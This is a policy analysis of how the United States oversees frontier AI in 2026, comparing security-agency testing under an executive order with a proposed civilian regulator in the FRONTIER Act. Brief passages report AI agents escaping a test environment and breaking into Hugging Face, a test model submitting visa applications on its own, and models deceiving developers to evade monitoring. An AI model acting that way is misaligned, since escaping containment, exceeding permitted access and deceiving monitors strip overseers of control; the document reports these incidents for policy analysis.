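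The President also told CISA to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make security tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, these tools could include the most capable hacking models. In the third provision, he asked the White House budget office to see whether existing grants could pay for work on AI that detects flaws. The order provides no new money and sets no target for how many hospitals or utilities the tools should reach.

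The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. According to Cybersecurity Dive, anyone can report a flaw, and the programme focuses on open-source software. By August it was feeding reports into a disclosure system that CISA already used. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle removes duplicates and checks the reports, and those that meet CISA's standards become cases in that system.

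Gold Eagle, the White House's AI-backed initiative for coordinating work on software vulnerabilities, could relieve the volunteers who now receive the same bug report from five people, but it cannot order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts found the government's promises overblown, though the programme could still help organisations decide what to fix first.

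A list of confirmed but unpatched flaws in American infrastructure would be extremely useful to an attacker, so data protection matters more than usual here. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) noted that in November the Treasury's financial-crimes office was investigating unauthorised access to some of its own systems. That breach shows that the Treasury, which hosts the list, is a target, although nothing connects the breach to Gold Eagle.

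The programme's legal basis is also weak. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, an official told reporters at the launch that the programme relied on a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, which was then due to expire in September. The official said the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

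Senator Mark Warner objected to the voluntary approach altogether, telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that it would put the banking system at risk. Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well, as FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported. Warner's objection is weakest for the banks themselves, because their supervisors can already make them fix poor security. Most of the software companies and AI developers that banks depend on have no comparable supervisor, so the objection is stronger for them.

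### A field that already mixes security and regulation

Anyone designing a system for infrastructure could build on existing arrangements. An American bank that suffers a serious attack may get help from the FBI, but it must also notify its banking regulator within 36 hours. Electricity companies receive warnings from CISA and the Energy Department, while an industry-funded body writes binding security standards for them, which a federal energy regulator approves. The health department can fine a hospital that fails to protect patients' electronic records.

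These roles usually stay separate even when they concern the same incident. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, tells organisations that reporting an attack to it doesn't satisfy any legal duty to notify a regulator. Making two reports adds work during an emergency, but the victim knows which one could lead to a penalty.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is harder to classify as either a security agency or a civilian regulator. It counts as a security agency because it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and exists to protect transport from attack. But it also writes binding rules for private companies, including those that run oil and gas pipelines.

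### Pipelines after Colonial

On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Colonial shut down the whole pipeline as a precaution, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the Southeast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on 12 May.

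Until then, the TSA had given pipeline companies only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. By the end of May it had ordered the most important operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to name a security coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. In July it added a long list of specific technical measures. It could move quickly because Congress had authorized it to issue urgent security directives without first asking for public comment.

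The July directive worked badly. Operators complained that the TSA had taken rules suited to office computers and applied them to the machines that run pipelines. An operator may have to stop the flow of fuel to restart a control system after an update, and the equipment's maker may not support the update at all.

In July 2022 the TSA replaced the prescriptive rules with four required outcomes. Operators had to separate their networks so that the pipeline could keep running if the office computers failed, control who had access, monitor for intruders, and reduce the risk from unpatched systems. Each company wrote its own plan for achieving these outcomes and, once the TSA approved it, had to follow it and test whether it worked. In November 2024 the TSA proposed permanent rules, this time through the ordinary public comment process.

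A body with emergency powers can impose duties within weeks, but it will probably get the details wrong if it doesn't know how the industry works. Frontier AI companies change their systems far more often than pipeline companies do, so a fixed list of measures would go out of date even sooner. But outcome-based rules require officials who can tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. It is also hard to know how much safer the rules have made pipelines, because there could be other reasons why there hasn't been another attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline.

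### Water inspections

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a civilian regulator, ran into trouble when it told states in March 2023 that their inspections of water systems must also cover cybersecurity. States already inspected these systems every few years to check their wells, pumps and treatment equipment. The EPA presented the new requirement as an interpretation of existing rules, so it did not go through the process for making a new rule.

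Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued in April, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without authority from Congress or the required public comment, and that small systems could not afford to comply. The utilities also doubted that inspectors trained in sanitation could assess a computer network. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the court ruled on whether it was lawful.

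About six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a control device at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation and the water stayed safe. Federal agencies said the hackers had probably got in because the device was exposed to the internet with a default password. An inspector with very little training could have spotted that, although Aliquippa might not have been due for an inspection in those months.

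The EPA's requirement was modest and the danger was real, but neither helped the agency in court. An agency that stretches an old power to cover a new risk may spend months in litigation and end up with nothing. The TSA could make a clumsy rule and fix it a year later because its basic authority was fairly secure. Any proposal for an existing regulator to inspect AI companies should therefore confirm that Congress has given it the power to do so.

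### Should AI companies be critical infrastructure?

Hackers might use AI to attack critical infrastructure, but AI companies also start to resemble such infrastructure themselves as hospitals and banks come to rely on their models. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems whose incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government has long divided these systems into 16 sectors, including information technology, so a large AI company could argue that it already qualifies.

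In the United States, designation as critical infrastructure brings a company more help than obligation. It can give the company a lead agency to call, a seat on the councils where officials and operators exchange information, and a better claim to early warnings. It doesn't by itself set any security standard. Congress told CISA in 2022 to write a rule requiring important operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but that duty comes from a separate law. Companies therefore have good reason to welcome the designation, though the public gets little in return.

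Other countries attach more consequences to critical-infrastructure status. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which at first meant mainly more government support in emergencies. A bill introduced in November 2025 would impose security and reporting duties on larger data centres. Australia already treats data storage and processing as a critical sector. Owners of the most important assets there must report serious incidents within 12 hours and maintain a risk-management programme.

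Data centres fit the idea of critical infrastructure better than AI developers do. If a data centre that holds hospital records goes down, patients suffer at once, whether or not it also runs AI. Theft of model weights fits the idea less well, though from the government's point of view it may be the worst thing that could happen to an AI company. A spy can copy the weights of an unreleased model without disrupting any customer's service, and no hospital yet depends on that model, so its loss would hardly count as a debilitating interruption.

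It would therefore make sense to designate data centres according to the services that depend on them, and to cover model weights through a separate duty on any developer of a sufficiently dangerous model. Designating every AI company would make the status less useful, since agencies can't give everyone priority, and would burden start-ups whose failure would have little effect on anyone else.

Companies that seek critical-infrastructure status should also consider the government assistance that comes with it. In a serious incident, an Australian minister can authorise the country's signals-intelligence agency to intervene in an operator's systems as a last resort, even if the operator objects. An AI company with customers around the world might find that harder to accept than a fine.

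## The case for putting security agencies in charge

Supporters of the first of the three main views want security agencies to test the most capable AI models before release, decide which are dangerous, and lead the government's dealings with AI companies. This goes well beyond having the NSA warn companies about spies, which almost nobody objects to. President Trump has combined this view with a second one, that AI companies should not face binding rules. The two views began with different people, and a person can accept either without the other.

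### Secret knowledge, speed and a single judge

An AI model can mislead a customer or give a patient bad advice, but existing agencies deal with harms like these every day. The case for putting security agencies in charge rests on the far smaller number of harms that could cripple a country. Of these, security officials worry most about attacks on computer networks and help with making weapons. After Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking skills, national security officials argued that intelligence agencies must evaluate any model with such skills before its release, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

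Any competent team of testers could establish that a new model can break into a common type of office router in an afternoon. But how alarmed the government should be depends on whether Chinese military hackers can already get into the router without the model's help, and whether power companies rely on the defence it has beaten. It may also depend on whether American spies are using the same flaw. The answers, where anyone knows them, are mostly secret. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons raises the same difficulty, since a tester who doesn't know how a real weapon works can't tell whether the model's explanation of one is right.

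Classifying a test may also stop adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this point in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, even though the paper criticizes the secrecy of the government's approach.

Supporters also argue that security agencies can act faster than regulators. Ordinary rule-making, with its public notice and comments, can take more than a year, and a developer may release several models in that time. A security agency with access to a model could test it one week and warn the likely victims the next.

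Finally, supporters of security-agency control would rather have one body than two. If one office has the intelligence and another tests the model, the testers may find a method of attack without realising that a foreign service started using it last month. The analysts who know about the foreign service may never think to check whether the model can do the same. The two offices can share information, but that takes time, security clearances and some goodwill.

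The need for secret knowledge is the strongest part of this case, but it is a stronger reason for several bodies to run classified tests than for one intelligence agency to control them all. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thinks the government should draw on the intelligence agencies' expertise in cybersecurity. But he points out that a model might also help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, which is outside the NSA's field, and that no single agency has all the knowledge needed to review a model. The Energy Department's weapons agency holds the nuclear secrets, and it already tests Anthropic's models.

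Speed depends more on legal powers than on the kind of agency. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 with a letter from the Commerce Secretary, so a civilian department can evidently move fast when it already has the authority.

### The dispute of May 2026

The Trump administration argued about this in the spring of 2026, and one insider called the dispute a "knife fight". The Next Web describes three factions. Commerce officials had been building up CAISI's testing agreements with companies. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to do the evaluating. A third group, made up of aides close to the industry, thought any regulation might slow American companies down.

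On 5 May, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. By the end of that week, the announcement was gone from the government's website. CAISI's staff had been ordered to take it down and given no explanation. Uren cites a *Washington Post* report that attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy, proposed a large AI evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that safety testing would become a national security function, which other countries would view as weaponised. Both objections are predictions about how others would behave. Even if they are correct,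 the intelligence agencies still know things that CAISI doesn't.

Some outsiders wanted both security agencies and civilian regulators to have a role. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the most capable hacking tools, as reported in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department involved. The NSA was already testing Mythos by then, according to several people familiar with the matter, so its early access was hardly in doubt. The argument was about who would control the evaluation.

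Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying he disliked parts of the order and worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI. According to The Next Web, the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government. After several prominent technology executives reportedly objected to it, Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

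No faction got everything it wanted from Executive Order 14409. The final text doesn't create an evaluation centre for the Director of National Intelligence or mention CAISI by name. It gives the NSA the most important decision in the testing process, and the aides who opposed regulation got a scheme that is voluntary for companies.

The signing didn't end the quarrel. Later in June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Cairncross had also fallen out with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Their disagreement gives reason to doubt that security-minded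 officials will agree once Commerce is no longer involved.

### How the test under the order works

The order's text in the Federal Register sets out the process in some detail. It runs as follows.

1. Three departments build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's hacking ability. They are the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA's director). They have to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which takes part through the director of NIST.
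2. The NSA's director decides the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other War Department officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The government accepts conditions on confidentiality, security and the use of the company's intellectual property.
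5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.
6. The developer decides when to release the model more widely.

In a hypothetical example, a company finishes training a model on 1 March and asks for a ruling. The NSA runs the benchmark and tells the company on 8 March that the model is over the threshold. The company gives the government access until 7 April, then lets a power company and two makers of operating systems use the model to look for flaws in their own products. It releases the model to the public in June. But the company could have skipped this process and released the model on 2 March without breaking any rule in the order.

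The 30 days are an upper limit, and they run before the release to partners, not the public. The public may therefore wait longer than a month, or no extra time if the government works while the company is still preparing its launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

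Commerce has a limited role. The three departments must consult it while they build the benchmark, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about the threshold. The text is slightly unclear about what the director decides. Read literally, it has the director decide the threshold, but Hickok takes the decision to include the final ruling on each model. That seems a natural way for the scheme to work, because somebody has to tell the company whether its model passed.

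The order falls well short of the ideal of one body that sees everything. Three departments share the lead, and several other offices have a right to be consulted. The tests also cover only hacking. A model that gave excellent instructions for growing a dangerous virus but couldn't hack into a computer would not be a covered frontier model.

The President added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model. This does not guarantee that developers will be free from licensing, because it applies only to the section on testing, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already have by law. Within two weeks of the signing, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic that Axios described as effectively a licensing regime.

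### Open-weight models and evidence of use

The three departments had until 1 August to set up the benchmark and the voluntary framework. That month the White House told leading developers that it would leave out models whose weights anyone can download, ExecutiveGov reported.

This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the security case. If testers find that a model on a company's own servers is too good at hacking, the company can restrict it or switch it off, as happened with Fable and Mythos in June. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, and users can often strip out the safeguards. Early testing is therefore most useful for models whose weights will be released, because they can be stopped only before release.

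There are some practical reasons for excluding open-weight models. Many come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, and American developers of open models might resent a month's delay that their Chinese competitors don't face. But the American developers could still have been invited to take part voluntarily, on the same terms as everyone else. The exclusion seems intended to protect open development from even the suggestion of review, and it reflects the preference for light rules rather than anything the intelligence agencies know.

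Little is publicly known about how the process has worked since. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to several companies about the voluntary tests. He did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model or whether the arrangement was fully running. A classified process could be active without outsiders knowing, so we can infer little from his silence. But without more disclosure, outsiders cannot yet point to a dangerous model caught because of the order.

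### The argument against binding rules

A law could require every developer to take part in a security agency's tests. The administration chose not to seek such a law, and its supporters give three main reasons.

The first consideration is the race with China. Trump wrote in the order that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If China builds a much better hacking model first, American rules about American models won't protect anyone from it. A company that is six months ahead would lose a third of its lead to a two-month approval process, assuming it could do nothing useful while it waited.

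This is a serious argument, but it applies only to rules that slow companies down. A requirement to log access to model weights might cost a company some money without delaying a launch. Other rules could help preserve the lead. A foreign intelligence service that steals an American model's weights gets the model's capabilities without having to develop them, so a binding security standard might do more for the American position than a faster release schedule.

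The second reason is that large companies may capture the rules, shaping them to suit themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. A $5 million safety audit, for example, would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but might force a start-up with 20 employees to close. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win such rules, which Anthropic denied.

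Capture is a real danger, though lawmakers can reduce it by exempting small developers. A voluntary system carries the same danger. Under the executive order, the government and the developer choose which organisations get a powerful model first. There are no published criteria, so a start-up left off the list would have no basis for an appeal. Hickok warns that this arrangement lets the administration pick winners and losers.

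The third reason is that the companies can police themselves. Their engineers understand the models better than any official does and can change a safeguard in an afternoon when a new problem appears, whereas a written rule may be out of date before it takes effect. Supporters would add that the companies have plenty to lose from a disaster, including their customers and their freedom from regulation.

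### The White House Accord

The government put this idea into practice on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, is not among the six.

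iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report, lists four commitments. The companies promised strong internal controls to keep track of what their models can do, internal teams to run the controls, cooperation with independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

CNA reported that the signatories met members of the administration on 3 December and agreed on some dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Among other things, the controls should prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

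The auditors should therefore arrive at least a month before the standards are due. That may be sensible if they help write good standards, but an auditor who helps design a company's controls will find it harder to criticise them later. The larger weakness is that each company sets its own minimum standards, so two companies could both receive a clean audit while doing quite different things.

The accord may have more force than the word "morally" implies. Clayton told CNBC that the government would deal with wrongdoing through the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The FTC has often acted against companies that broke their own privacy promises, and a developer that advertised an independent safety audit but never had one could face a similar case. It is less clear whether the FTC could act on a broken promise made only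 to the President, or against a company that followed a weak standard.

Prosecutors may also put some pressure on companies to adopt the accord's controls. According to Bracewell, the Justice Department's task force will write guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures in AI cases. American prosecutors often treat a company more leniently if it had a serious compliance programme before the offence, and they might come to regard the accord's controls as evidence of one.

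Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry go further and set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Stockbrokers in the United States already have one, FINRA, which writes rules for its members and fines those who break them. But the law requires brokers who deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a civilian regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The AI industry's version would be much weaker than FINRA unless Congress gave some public body a role like the SEC's.

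### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton has become the most visible example of a security official in charge of AI policy. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and named him chair. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the other members, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Bessent. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

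The force coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump asked it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Its final report is to cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

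The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, so its 120 days should end around 12 February 2027. It set up three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, which is to design a system for companies to warn of breaches early. Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Cairncross run a separate group that follows up on the accord. Sacks will lead the President's science advisers in a study of risks, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and the control of models.

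The Super Intelligence Force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force had already taken up its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force was focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington so far. Democrats were less impressed, and Representative Lori Trahan complained that the force had no lasting strategy backed by the authority of Congress.

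In the latest meeting with the companies, on 3 December, officials repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret messages, pose no immediate and widespread threat. A government needs its intelligence agencies for this kind of judgement because they know which codes matter most and may know what foreign services can break.

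Much of the force's other work has little to do with intelligence, and Clayton's most relevant experience for dealing with companies comes from civilian regulation. He became Director of National Intelligence only in August 2026, after a long career in corporate law, and he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Under his leadership, the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, which produced over $10 billion in penalties and repayments. He has cited the risk-management methods of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for AI.

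Although a security official leads the force, it also relies on civilian bodies to compel anyone. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the spy agencies and can't fine an AI company, but Ferguson's FTC and the Justice Department can take one to court.

### Expertise without voluntarism

The claims about secret knowledge concern expertise. If they are right, people with access to intelligence should help design the hacking test and interpret the results, whether or not the test is mandatory for companies. The benefits of having one body also concern expertise, although they depend on how well two bodies could share what they know.

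The voluntary framework, the bar on licensing, the exclusion of open-weight models and the accord rest on a preference about how far government should constrain business. The arguments about China and regulatory capture can support that preference, but knowing foreign hackers' secrets doesn't make anyone a better judge of those arguments. The argument about speed supports the preference only in part. It counts against slow rule-making, but an agency with emergency powers might act faster than one that has to negotiate with each company.

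Governments have already put both civilian and security agencies in charge of both voluntary and binding oversight. CAISI is a civilian body with voluntary agreements, and the EU's AI Office is a civilian body with binding powers. The executive order put a security agency in charge of a voluntary test, while the TSA, which also has a security mission, imposes binding rules on pipelines. Congress could require every large developer to submit its models to the NSA, or it could leave all testing voluntary and give it to CAISI.

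The two halves of the administration's position are in some tension. If a model might be so dangerous that only the NSA can judge it, it is odd to let the developer decide whether the NSA sees it. Defenders can reply that the leading companies have been willing to cooperate and want the government's contracts and protection. That may well be enough for companies that already have agreements with CAISI, but it does not address a developer that builds an equally capable model and would rather not know what testing would find.

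## The case for a civilian regulator

A developer that would rather not know what testing would find can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Supporters of a civilian regulator want a public body outside defence and intelligence to write binding rules for frontier developers, check that companies follow them, and penalise those that don't. They can accept that foreign spies are a serious threat and still doubt that this threat should determine who supervises everything else.

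### Harms without an enemy

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The same week, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a system's escape from its developer's test environment as a reason for a new law on frontier AI. In a press release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), she argued that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". Intelligence agencies monitor adversaries, and this kind of accident doesn't involve one.

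AI can also cause more ordinary harms. A chatbot might tell a customer to take two medicines that are dangerous together, or a model that screens job applicants might mark down those with foreign names. The classified test under Executive Order 14409 would detect neither, because it measures only hacking. The Brennan Center is concerned that treating AI as a security matter hides such harms. That concern seems fair for any office that measures only one danger, since officials tend to act on what they have measured.

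The argument from breadth shows that civilian bodies must deal with consumer protection and civil rights, as some already do. Those bodies may still be the wrong ones to judge whether a model can hack into a power station.

Supporters also want published rules. A company can then find out what the government expects before it spends a billion dollars on training, and can go to court if an official goes beyond the rule. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 by letter. Published rules also protect the public, because if the standard is secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials let a favoured company off lightly.

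### Whom companies and foreign governments trust

Commerce officials opposed the plan for an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. According to The Next Web, they thought only civilian testing could keep the industry's trust and still let the government see new models early.

A company might be more reluctant to share an unreleased model with an intelligence agency than with CAISI. With its safeguards removed for testing, the model is an excellent hacking tool. CAISI has little use for it once testing is finished, but an intelligence agency might want to keep it.

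The officials' warning about foreign reactions also matters commercially. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could access the data. The rulings show that foreign institutions are prepared to disrupt American technology companies' business over what American spies might do, although those cases concerned surveillance and a model test needn't involve any customer's data.

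AI companies have not cooperated only with civilian regulators, and they seem to judge each agency by what it asks for. The Energy Department's weapons agency and the NSA were both already testing Anthropic's models while the officials were arguing. But Anthropic had also refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk as a result.

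This argument also doesn't fully support a civilian regulator. The Commerce officials were defending CAISI, which can't fine anyone. Companies that trust a civilian agency to test their models might still be wary of one that can inspect and fine them.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is the most detailed American plan for a civilian regulator. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the House bill. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and receive the reports. The bill includes all five parts of a regulatory function, from a published standard to a right to contest the result.

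The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The duties increase with the size of the company, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a covered model | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year |
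| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

A safety framework is the company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or even to use internally, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company writes the plan, but the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements after public notice and comment. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company sets its own minimum.

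The auditor checks each year whether the company followed its framework. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

For very large developers, the licensed organisation has the harder task of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A security specialist can estimate how hard it would be to steal a model, but it is much less clear how they should weigh that danger against benefits such as faster drug discovery. Two honest assessors could disagree about the same evidence, so much would depend on the Under Secretary's rules for these assessments.

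Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Such incidents include unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries would have covered models like Mythos before their release.

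A company that breaks these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports would bring the case.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition excludes the chatbot's bad medical advice and the biased hiring model. The argument from breadth may justify a civilian regulator, but this one would cover accidents and leave consumer protection and civil rights to other laws.

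The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how quickly training methods for language models improved between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continues, a developer two years from now could match a model trained at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing power, and the bill would not apply. The leading companies would probably stay covered because they keep training larger models. Developers a year or two behind them are the most likely to escape coverage, and their models could still be dangerous.

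### The power to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use, or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users or purposes.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March. Normally the developer would first get a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip that step if there is no time. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April, after giving the developer all the information behind the order and showing that the evidence is adequate. A final order issued on 12 April would last until 11 July, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. If the Secretary issued no final order, the provisional one would lapse by 15 April.

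The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until then courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. So a company could lose about six weeks before a judge looks at its case. Anyone who violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These would be the strongest powers over frontier AI in American law, and they would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult that official before making a finding, but can ignore the advice. The regulator would therefore be civilian without being independent of the President. Insulating its decisions from politics would require a different design, such as a commission whose members serve fixed terms.

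The bill does not name any intelligence or security agency. Commerce could ask the NSA for help, but the NSA would not have to give it. The Secretary must send every emergency order to four committees of Congress, and neither intelligence committee is among them. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for national security reasons may postpone its public report if it sends the report to the Under Secretary. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so the regulator could not treat an agency's lawful use of a model as a catastrophic risk.

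The bill would take some power away from security agencies. An emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still act on other grounds, and they might describe such a restriction as an export control, in which case a court would have to decide whether the description was honest.

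The hearing rule could discourage the NSA from sharing intelligence with the Secretary. If that intelligence helped persuade the Secretary, the developer would be entitled to see it, and the bill makes no exception for classified information.

### From the June draft to the next Congress

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It was 269 pages long, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and covered jobs, research and education as well as frontier models.

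According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office, the draft would have put CAISI in charge, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would have licensed the outside assessors for every developer with revenue above $500 million. Developers would have had 15 days to report most serious incidents. The summary describes protection for whistleblowers, which the July bill lacks, but it doesn't describe a power to suspend models, which the July bill adds. Overall, the regulator in the July bill is stronger but has a narrower job.

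The sponsors also changed how the bill would treat state law. The draft would have blocked state laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, but only for three years. The July bill would block new state duties on developers in just three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting), with no end date.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December. By mid-November, the original bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

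The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet out. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

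The bill will die when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so someone will have to reintroduce it. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is likely to chair the committee by then, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

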